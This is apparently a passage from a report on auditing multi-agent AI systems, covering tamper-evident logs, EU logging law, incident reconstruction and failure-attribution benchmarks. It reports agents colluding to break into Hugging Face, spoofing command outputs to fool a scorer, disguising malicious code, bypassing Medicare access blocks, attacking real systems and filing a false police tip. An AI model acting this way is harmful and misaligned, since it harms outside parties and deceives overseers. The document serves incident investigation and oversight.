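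The 8.3 milliseconds cover the software's work, such as sending the call to Aegis and checking the rules, but not the time a person takes to review a call or the cost of storing records for months. Aegis records which agent made a call more reliably than it records the chain of delegation behind it. For example, it might log the clinic's order without linking it to the manager's mandate. Nian and colleagues, who built both tools, have not yet used them for a complete audit of a deployed system.

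### Making later changes visible

A tamper-evident record lets readers detect changes made after it was written. Most designs rely on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

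A hash chain uses this property to link records in order. Suppose a log contains four records: the buying agent's question (r₁), the sales agent's answer (r₂), the check (r₃) and the order (r₄). If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the software calculates:

- h₁ = H(r₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃)
- h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ r₄)

If someone later changes the answer in r₂ from "120 volts" to "230 volts", the stored h₂ no longer matches. Recalculating h₂ makes h₃ wrong, and recalculating h₃ makes h₄ wrong. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all three. Others can then detect the change only if one of them kept a copy of the original h₄. The log's owner therefore needs to send the latest hash to an outsider regularly, before any dispute begins.

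A digital signature adds proof of who vouched for a record. Nian and colleagues rank logs at four levels of protection: none, append-only (where the system blocks deletion and reordering), hash-chained and signed. Even at the highest level, a company that holds its own signing key could alter a record and sign the new version, though anyone who had kept the earlier version could detect the change. Similarly, if the supplier writes a log in June and first signs it in December, the signature cannot show that nobody changed the log in between.

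A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes it possible to check one record without seeing the others. The software first hashes each of the four records separately, then combines the hashes in pairs:

- a₁ = H(r₁), a₂ = H(r₂), a₃ = H(r₃), a₄ = H(r₄)
- b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄)
- root = H(b₁ ‖ b₂)

The log's owner gives the root to outsiders. To prove later that the sales agent's answer was in the log, the owner shows an arbitrator the record r₂ and the hashes a₁ and b₂. The arbitrator hashes r₂ to get a₂, hashes a₁ and a₂ together to get b₁, and hashes b₁ and b₂ together to get the root. If the result matches the root given to outsiders, r₂ was one of the original records. The arbitrator never sees the other three records. With four records, the proof takes two extra hashes, and with about a million it takes only 20.

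Short records need extra protection. If a hidden record contained only a voltage, anyone with its hash could hash "120" and "230" and see which matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how to use such trees for logs that keep growing. Their design can also prove that today's log begins with all of yesterday's records, unchanged. A dishonest company could still keep two logs and show one to its customers and the other to a regulator. Each log would pass every check, so the customers and the regulator would have to compare roots to discover the difference.

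### Who keeps the log

The simplest arrangement is for each company to keep its own log. This is cheap and keeps business information private, but the other side has to trust the company not to alter the log. The supplier's log would be strong evidence against the supplier if it contained the promise of 120 volts, but the clinic would have good reason to doubt the log if it contained a warning about 230 volts that the clinic never received.

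An outside log-keeper reduces this problem by storing copies of the records or only their hashes. If it stores only hashes, it can later confirm that a record existed at a certain time without having read it. The companies must then keep the records themselves, because nobody can recover a lost message from its hash. They also have to trust the log-keeper not to backdate entries for a favoured customer or go out of business. Sending the same hash to two unrelated log-keepers makes cheating harder.

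Several organisations each keep a copy of a shared ledger and add entries by an agreed procedure. No single member can rewrite it unnoticed, although a large enough group might. A public blockchain lets anyone take part, while a permissioned ledger admits only approved members, such as the companies on a marketplace. Shared ledgers make most sense when the participants do not trust any one of them to keep the log, but they are also the hardest to keep confidential.

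*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) addresses this problem with a design for an airline that needs hotel rooms after a disrupted flight. The airline's agent negotiates with three competing hotels through signed records. When it accepts an offer, the acceptance includes an identifier calculated from the offer's exact content, so neither side can later substitute different terms. The same technique would stop the pump supplier from claiming that the clinic had accepted a later offer listing 230 volts.

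The hotels must not see each other's prices, so each can read only its own exchange with the airline. For the hotels, the shared record works much like three private channels, and only the airline can see all the deals together. Eberhardt and Habiba found no evidence that their design works better than ordinary messages with equally good controls. They suggest the design might help the airline's own agents, especially ones that join late or restart after a failure, understand how earlier agents made a decision.

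Like a signature, all these methods protect false entries as well as true ones. Even if a ledger perfectly preserved the words "120 volts", the clinic would need other evidence, such as the label on a pump or an engineer's test, to prove that the promise was false.

A log also cannot prove that an unrecorded message never existed. Suppose the supplier claims that its agent sent a correction before the order, through a channel that neither company logged. Numbering the messages would expose the deletion of a recorded message, because it would leave a gap, but would not reveal a message that was never numbered. The companies could agree in advance that only messages with a signed receipt count. Without a receipt, the correction would then have no effect, even if the supplier's agent had sent it.

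### Reasoning text as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store this text with the trace. It may contain information that the agent's actions do not reveal. For example, the buying agent might have written, "No data sheet is attached, but the supplier confirmed 120 volts, so I will order." This would strongly suggest that the agent had noticed the missing data sheet. The clinic could then change its instructions so that the agent stops when a data sheet is missing.

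The written reasoning is weaker evidence of what caused the decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested models after showing them example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models on questions that came with hints about the answers. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may have different rates, but these results are a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a complete account of a decision.

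An explanation written after the event deserves even less weight, because it will probably come from a new instance, which can only guess unless it has the old records. Reasoning saved at the time at least shows what the original instance wrote before it replied, but some developers give customers only a summary, which may leave out the relevant passage.

An investigator can compare the agent's stated reasoning with other parts of the trace. If the buying agent wrote that it had read a data sheet, the trace should include a step where it opened one. If that step is missing and the log covers all of the agent's tools, the statement is probably false. Testing whether a particular message caused the order requires more work, such as running the agent again without that message.

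### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on logs for AI systems, but they cover only systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in certain regulated products. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation.

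Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, applies to providers, the Act's term for companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 26, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies to deployers. The system's purpose may require a longer period, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the minimum. Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control, so when agents from two companies deal with each other, each company may have to preserve only its own half of the exchange.

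None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market when its date arrives will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

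The Act also leaves open much of what a log must contain. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems, and it does not require hash chains or signatures. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide advises companies to choose what to record based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. A company could therefore keep a log for the required six months and still lack a field needed to settle a dispute. Technical standards may eventually give more detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

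*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of technical events will not be enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The clinic's log would also need to show who decided that an $8,000 order could go ahead without a signature, and what that person knew at the time. This is a reasonable aim, but it would mean recording more about employees as well as agents.

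The AI Act does not govern a sale between two US companies, and even in Europe an agent that buys pumps would probably not count as high-risk. US rules depend more on the industry. Federal health privacy rules require the clinic to record activity in systems that contain electronic patient information, but its purchasing software may not hold any. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, and a US federal court can penalise it for losing them. As soon as the wrong pumps arrive, the clinic should therefore ask the supplier to preserve its agent's logs.

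### Privacy and trade secrets

A detailed trace can contain patients' names, employees' mistakes, prices and passwords. The longer a company keeps it, the more people may read it and the more a hacker can steal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs as a baseline for planning when to delete them.

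Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for a dispute. US sales law usually gives a buyer four years to sue over defective goods. If the clinic stored the pumps and first plugged them in eight months later, it could still have a claim, but the supplier might already have deleted its log. One solution is for the clinic to keep the order, the supplier's promise and the mandate for four years, and delete unrelated messages much sooner, though it would have to guess which messages might matter later.

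Deletion can also conflict with tamper evidence, because removing a record from a simple hash chain leaves a gap that a reader cannot check. A company can avoid this by storing each message separately and putting only its hash, calculated with a random number, in the chain. If it later deletes the message and the random number, the chain can still be checked, and the remaining hash shows that a record existed but no longer what it contained. Shared records are harder to delete, since other participants may have copies. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that in the network they used, deleting a record does not remove the copies that others have already received.

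To protect business secrets, companies should limit who can see a log rather than how long they keep it. In a dispute over voltage, the supplier doesn't need to see the clinic's $9,000 spending limit, and the clinic doesn't need to see what the supplier charges other customers. With a Merkle tree, each company can reveal only the relevant messages and prove that they come from the original log. But a company could leave out a message that hurts its case. A neutral examiner could check both full logs for such omissions, under a duty to keep everything else confidential.

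Nian and colleagues suggest other ways to protect privacy, including selective recording, redaction and encryption, but have not established which preserve enough detail for an audit. Redaction is risky when nobody yet knows what went wrong. For example, if the clinic's software automatically removed product specifications from old logs as confidential, it would also remove the voltage.

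## Reconstructing an incident from incomplete records

Suppose the supplier deletes its sales agent's log before the clinic asks for it. The clinic still has its own trace, including the signed promise of 120 volts. An investigator has to work out what probably happened from the remaining records, and distinguish what they establish from what they only suggest.

The largest public example concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the week of the incident. For the investigation,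 two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### Preserving the evidence and checking that it is complete

An investigator first copies the records before anyone can delete or change them, hashes each copy and notes who made it and when. For the pump order, the investigator would copy the agents' instructions and the supplier's catalogue as it stood on the day of the sale, and would also keep one of the pumps.

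A delay in copying records can make them less reliable, even when nobody deletes anything on purpose. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI says that by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the board, so they could have altered the messages. METR found no successful deletions or edits in the transcripts it had and thought major changes unlikely, but could not rule them out.

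METR needed three visits to obtain more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR picked messages at random and looked for their authors in the transcripts. It could match only three of 15 attack-related messages to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity.

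OpenAI then supplied a broader set, the ExploitGym transcripts from that week that mentioned the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact step that wrote each one and found the likely author of six more. Only one message had no identified author, so agents outside the set probably wrote no more than about 5% of the board's messages. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

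The same test would work on the pump order if the supplier produced a partial log. The investigator could pick messages at random from the clinic's log and look for each one in the supplier's.

### Putting events in order

Two companies' clocks rarely agree exactly. An investigator can estimate the difference from a message and its reply. Suppose the logs show these times:

- t₁ = 10:14:05, when the clinic sends its question (clinic's clock)
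- t₂ = 10:11:06, when the supplier receives it (supplier's clock)
- t₃ = 10:11:07, when the supplier replies (supplier's clock)
- t₄ = 10:14:08, when the clinic receives the reply (clinic's clock)

If both messages took equally long to arrive, the supplier's clock differs from the clinic's by ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2 = (−179 − 181) / 2 = −180 seconds, which means it is three minutes behind. The messages spent a total of two seconds in transit, so the estimate can be wrong by at most one second.

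METR had a harder problem, because its transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. It looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date. It then assumed that all the steps between two such moments took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, ten steps later, 10:20, METR would place the third step at 10:06.

To check this method, METR hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time, though one was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy in stretches where they are rare. The method is good enough to show when the attack grew and faded, but it is less reliable for deciding which of two agents discovered something first.

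Names can also make it hard to identify agents in the records. The clinic's "buying agent" might appear in the supplier's log only as a customer number. The agents on the message board chose their own names, and METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project. It didn't learn until the third visit that PHASEONE was an agent and one of the main organisers.

### Tracing who influenced whom

With the events in order, the investigator can draw a graph in which each event is a point and each arrow shows that information from one event reached another. A message that an agent never opened gets no arrow. METR matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and counted a message as read only if the agent did something with it. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to the organiser METR had first mistaken for a project stage.

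An arrow shows that information arrived, which is weaker than showing that it changed the outcome. For the pump order, the investigator's findings might look like this:

| Statement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The sales agent promised 120 volts | Its signed reply | Established |
| The buying agent had the reply before it ordered | The clinic's trace | Established if the trace is genuine |
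| The reply led to the order | The trace shows no other source for the pump's voltage | Inferred |
| The checking agent compared the voltages | "Pass" fits either answer | Unknown |
| The supplier's catalogue gave the wrong voltage | The supplier deleted its log | Unknown |

The account should also mark when gaps in the records start and end, so that readers do not mistake missing evidence for inactivity. Some of the computers running OpenAI's agents reset during the week, which erased recent steps from the transcripts and the agents' memory. One agent wrote that it could see messages on the board that it did not remember sending. Those messages survived because the board was a separate record.

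### Counting participants and testing explanations

METR's two headline counts are based on different kinds of evidence. The figure of 1,200 agents matches a text search that returned 1,196 transcripts mentioning the board. For the figure of 700, a language model read the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped prepare the attack. Some of the flagged agents may have taken part only briefly.

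Motives require more inference. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the exercises. METR concluded that most were more interested in how the automated scorer worked. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents had already worked out what the correct answers would be. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by other means, so a stolen solution would have had limited use. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included such a check.

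METR also had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
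| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two motives overlap too much to tell from the table alone which mattered more. When the AI agents had to choose one main motive for each participant, they chose the scorer for about 60% of participants and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. The labels also depend on written reasoning, which can give an incomplete account of why an agent acted.

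Rerunning an agent with one detail changed is a more direct test. Anthropic did this after its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during an evaluation that was supposed to be a simulation. One possible explanation was that the model had believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that they were real and reran the model from that point. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so its belief in the simulation cannot be the whole explanation.

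The clinic could test the sales agent in a similar way, by asking about the pump once with a correct catalogue and once with a wrong one. If the agent said "120 volts" only with the wrong catalogue, the catalogue would be the more likely cause. The clinic would need to repeat the test many times, because the agent's answers may vary. METR could not rerun the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

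### Altered transcripts and unreliable analysts

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, METR found results that did not come from the command shown. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small experiments, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. METR looked for subtler changes and found none, but a successful forgery might be undetectable, and an earlier search for deception had missed even the obvious cases.

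The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one of those agents disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

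GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the attacking agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Having a different company's model repeat part of the work would reduce this risk, although models from different companies can share errors.

### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives. Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor can still tell which agent wrote each part. Their method, implicit execution tracing, watermarks the text as the agents write it, so it has to be running before the incident. A secret key slightly changes each agent's choice of words, and an auditor with the keys can later look for the pattern.

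In a simplified version, an agent's key marks half of all words, and the agent slightly prefers the marked ones. A 200-word passage by another writer would contain about 100 marked words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7. One with 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that, which is strong evidence that the agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues move a window along the text, score each stretch and look for points where the author changes.

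The tests used groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The recovered passages overlapped the true ones by 81% to 84%, measured as the text they share divided by all the text in either. The method also recovered the order of the agents' passages in the final document well, with similarity scores of 0.91 to 0.95. That order may differ from the order in which the agents communicated.

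Nian and colleagues then damaged the evidence by removing all agent identifiers, shuffling the boundaries between turns, or replacing sensitive information with placeholders. With all identifiers removed, the method's attributions were correct only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the alternatives. An arbitrator could hardly rely on a method with that accuracy. *Auditable Agents* does not explain why the result is so far below 82%, and the two figures may measure different things.

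Even the better results assume that every agent's operator uses the watermark and that the auditor can get the keys. Nobody in these experiments tried to remove the signal, and Nian and colleagues list deliberate attacks on it as an open problem. The method would do little for the clinic, because "Yes, 120 volts" is too short to carry a statistical pattern, and knowing who wrote it would not show whether anyone approved the order.

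### Who noticed, and who was told

An investigation cannot start until someone notices the incident, and the people affected may wait longer still to be told. Hugging Face noticed, contained and announced the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

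In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test connected to the internet, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic found the cases by searching 481 million of its own past transcripts. Four models had reached the open internet, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

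In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further actions on real websites. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip carried a spam label, so it may have done little harm, but people who think a message is spam have no reason to investigate it. Only Anthropic's records could readily show that its model had sent the tip.

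The longest delay of the three followed a breach in Australia. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past repeated access blocks on the country's Medicare statistics service. The AI Incident Database records that the agent opened nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server, though there is no known access to personal Medicare information. The government did not hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The September date alone does not show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach and how much came after.

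### When several companies hold the evidence

Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. The evidence needed to reconstruct these failures can also be beyond any single organisation's reach. In the Hugging Face case, one company held nearly all the agents' transcripts, but METR still needed three visits to get a nearly complete set. Some agents had also shared files through outside services that METR's copy of the board did not cover.

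The clinic's investigator starts with fewer records, because the supplier may refuse to hand over any without a court order, and logs may be deleted on schedule while the two companies argue.

The two logs can at least be checked against each other, since every message between the companies should appear in both. If the promise of 120 volts is in both logs at matching times, neither company can easily deny it. If the supplier's log contains a correction that the clinic's log lacks, then the message got lost, the clinic deleted it or the supplier invented it.

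According to Nian and colleagues, it is an open problem how several companies that each hold part of a trace could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole trace. For now, the companies would need a neutral examiner.

### Reporting duties and investigators with access rights

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones more deeply. Independent researchers would ideally carry out these investigations or at least review them, The Decoder reported. A legal duty to report would go further, because companies could no longer decide whether to tell anyone.

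California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Its definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip to the police would probably not count.

A deadline that starts at discovery does nothing to speed up detection either, and may discourage companies from looking for incidents. Organizations can also miss the deadline. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, reported 165 data breaches to the country's privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. It reported 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of the breach, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A useful duty would therefore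 need to penalize late reports and require companies to monitor their agents and to preserve their records from the moment they suspect an incident.

Access rights would address a different weakness, which is that investigators depend on the company's permission. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and the two agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the later compromise of its own systems. It could remove any nonpublic information from the published text, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where its text notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it was aware that its work might discourage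 companies from inviting investigators in future.

An investigator with legal powers could examine an incident without being invited. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand records and question witnesses. A similar body for AI could have obtained logs from both OpenAI and Hugging Face and chosen its own questions, but it would have to protect trade secrets and details that could help other attackers. Employees who spoke openly to METR might also be more guarded with an official who could compel them to answer. US law reduces this problem for plane crashes by barring the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

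No public body would investigate a dispute over $8,000 worth of pumps. For ordinary purchases, a marketplace could write more limited versions of these powers into its terms. Each company would have to freeze its logs when the other files a complaint, and give an examiner the messages from that sale within a few days.

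## Identifying the agent and step that caused a failure

Once an investigator has reconstructed the pump order, the clinic can ask which agent made it fail, and at which step. A person could answer quickly from a few messages, but longer transcripts take much more work. The experts who labelled failures for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) spent about 31 minutes on each transcript from a hand-built system, even though those transcripts averaged only 33 steps. In automated failure attribution, a program, usually a language model, reads the transcript of a failed task and identifies the responsible agent and the step that made the task fail.

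### The decisive error

Most methods look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the task succeed. Let τ be the transcript of a run, and let Ω(τ) be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent at step t had acted correctly and all the agents had continued from there. In a failed run, the decisive step is

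t* = min {t : step t is a mistake and Ω(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1}

and the responsible agent, a*, is the one that acted at t*. Leaving out the start of the task, the pump order has six steps:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | Tells the buying agent to buy 40 pumps that run on 120 volts |
| 2 | Buying | Asks whether the supplier's pump runs on 120 volts |
| 3 | Sales | Answers "Yes, 120 volts" |
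| 4 | Buying | Sends a draft order to the checking agent |
| 5 | Checking | Passes the order |
| 6 | Buying | Places the order |

The decisive error is the false answer from the supplier's agent in step 3, because a true answer would have led the buying agent to look for another pump. But the clinic cannot repair the supplier's agent, so its engineer may take the false answer as given and look for the earliest mistake by one of the clinic's own agents. That mistake is in step 4, where the buying agent drafts an order without having seen a data sheet.

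A different rule gives a third answer from the same facts. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an error as recoverable while a later agent still has the job of catching it. If that agent misses the error, the paper attributes the failure to the missed check, which here is the checking agent's pass at step 5.

### Agent accuracy and step accuracy

Researchers test these methods on benchmarks, which are collections of failed transcripts with the responsible agent and decisive step already labelled. For N transcripts, let âᵢ and t̂ᵢ be the agent and step that a method names for transcript i, and let aᵢ* and tᵢ* be the labels. Then:

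- agent accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ*]
- step accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[t̂ᵢ = tᵢ*]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the label for the pump order is the clinic engineer's choice, the buying agent at step 4. A method that outputs "buying agent, step 6" scores 100% for the agent and 0% for the step on this transcript. Some methods identify the agent and the step separately, so they can also get the step right but the agent wrong. One might output "checking agent, step 4" because the buying agent addressed the draft order to the checking agent.

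Methods usually identify the agent more accurately than the step, since a transcript has fewer agents than steps. In the pump order, the buying agent is at fault and takes half the steps, so a method that always named the agent with the most steps would be right without using the transcript's content. If engineers know the agent, they know whose instructions to examine, but knowing the step gives them a better idea of what to change.

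### The first benchmark and its missing inputs

Research on automated failure attribution grew quickly after the release of the Who&When benchmark in 2025. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs: 126 from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents. Most of the tasks were questions that required web search or other tools.

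Prompted language models judged the benchmark's transcripts in three ways. They read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step until they found the mistake, or used binary search, repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that random guessing finds about 19% of the decisive steps in the shorter CaptainAgent transcripts and 4% in the longer Magentic-One ones. The step score may therefore have been no better than chance.

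The task was difficult partly because the transcripts contain what each agent wrote but not everything it was given to read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the transcript. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures, with each agent's inputs and configuration and the software needed to rerun the task. When they hid the inputs and configuration from one of their better methods, its accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%, and its accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%. The clinic likewise cannot see everything the supplier's sales agent was given to read.

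### How far experts agree on the labels

Researchers score these methods against expert labels, so the scores are only as reliable as the labels. For Who&When, experts labelled the failures over several rounds and settled their differences by consensus. TraceElephant's experts also began by working independently. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement before the experts discussed the uncertain cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

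Agreement was much lower in the study by In and colleagues, who asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 transcripts. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. This task was looser than finding the earliest error, so some of the disagreement may come from how many steps each expert chose to mark. The experts also had different ideas of what a competent agent would have done. In the pump order, one expert might mark step 2 because the buying agent should have asked for a data sheet, while another might think a simple question was a reasonable start.

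Benchmarks with a single correct answer make models look worse than they are, according to In and colleagues. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with the experts' votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on transcripts from the hand-built system and 0.79 on shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different developers raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82. The models identify many of the steps that experts find suspicious, but the measure gives credit for partly correct rankings, so a good score does not mean that a model can pick out the one step that matters most.

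Another way to get reliable labels is to cause failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, replayed successful runs up to a chosen step, inserted an error and let the agents continue. This produced 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset kept only the cases where the inserted error turned success into failure, so the cause was known.

Inserted errors can leave clues, however. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) found that the Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro include a log of the orchestrator's instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, the inserted error was the only message that differed from this log. A method could find the error in those runs by comparing the messages with the log, without understanding the task. Guo and colleagues removed the log before running their tests.

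### Searching, training, tracing and replaying

The simplest methods give a language model the transcript and ask it to find the mistake. A model that reads the whole transcript at once often finds the right part but not the exact step. When Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.2 this way on Who&When in *DeFA*, it found the exact step only 17.9% of the time, but came within three steps of it 68.5% of the time. Binary search repeatedly asks the model which half of the remaining transcript contains the mistake. It needs only seven questions for a transcript of 128 steps, but one wrong answer discards the half that contains the mistake. Binary search found the exact step more often than reading everything at once in Deng and colleagues' tests (31.5%), but less than half as often in Chen and colleagues' tests on TraceElephant.

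A developer can also train a model specifically for failure attribution, which requires many labelled failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created more than 2,000 for *AgenTracer* in two ways. First, they corrupted one step in a successful run and let the agents continue. If the task then failed, the corrupted step became the label. For the pump order, they could have taken a run in which the sales agent truthfully said "230 volts" and the clinic bought a different pump, and changed the answer to "120 volts". Second, they took failed runs and had a model that knew the correct answer propose a correction to each step in turn. They labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error.

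Zhang and colleagues used these examples to train Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for naming the right agent and step. On Who&When, the trained model outperformed the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Because agents behave differently from run to run, a corrected run might succeed by luck. The procedure would then label a harmless step as the decisive error.

DeFA traces how information moved between steps. A language model draws a graph showing which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, follows their effects forward and their sources backward, and compares the candidates. In one Who&When run, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12. At step 16, a second agent compared it with another ranking but overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16,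 because the table from step 12 contained the film. When Deng and colleagues hid the links showing how errors spread but kept the same candidate steps, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

A link between two steps does not show whether the second agent misused good information or passed on bad information. BLADE therefore checks the most important handoffs for misreadings, unverified claims and errors inherited from earlier steps. In the pump order, it could tell a buying agent that misread "230 volts" as "120 volts" from one that accepted a false answer without checking it. These checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over using the links alone, at an estimated cost of $1.90 for all 1,228 transcripts in the study.

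Investigators can also check a suspected error by replay, the kind of rerun that Anthropic used to test an explanation of Mythos 5's attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests, replay raised accuracy at identifying the step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and at identifying the agent by less than one point. Replay needs a working copy of the whole system, and the clinic would not have a copy of the supplier's agent. Liao and colleagues instead ask a language model to judge whether a correction would have made the task succeed. This works when nobody can rerun the agents, but the result is only a prediction.

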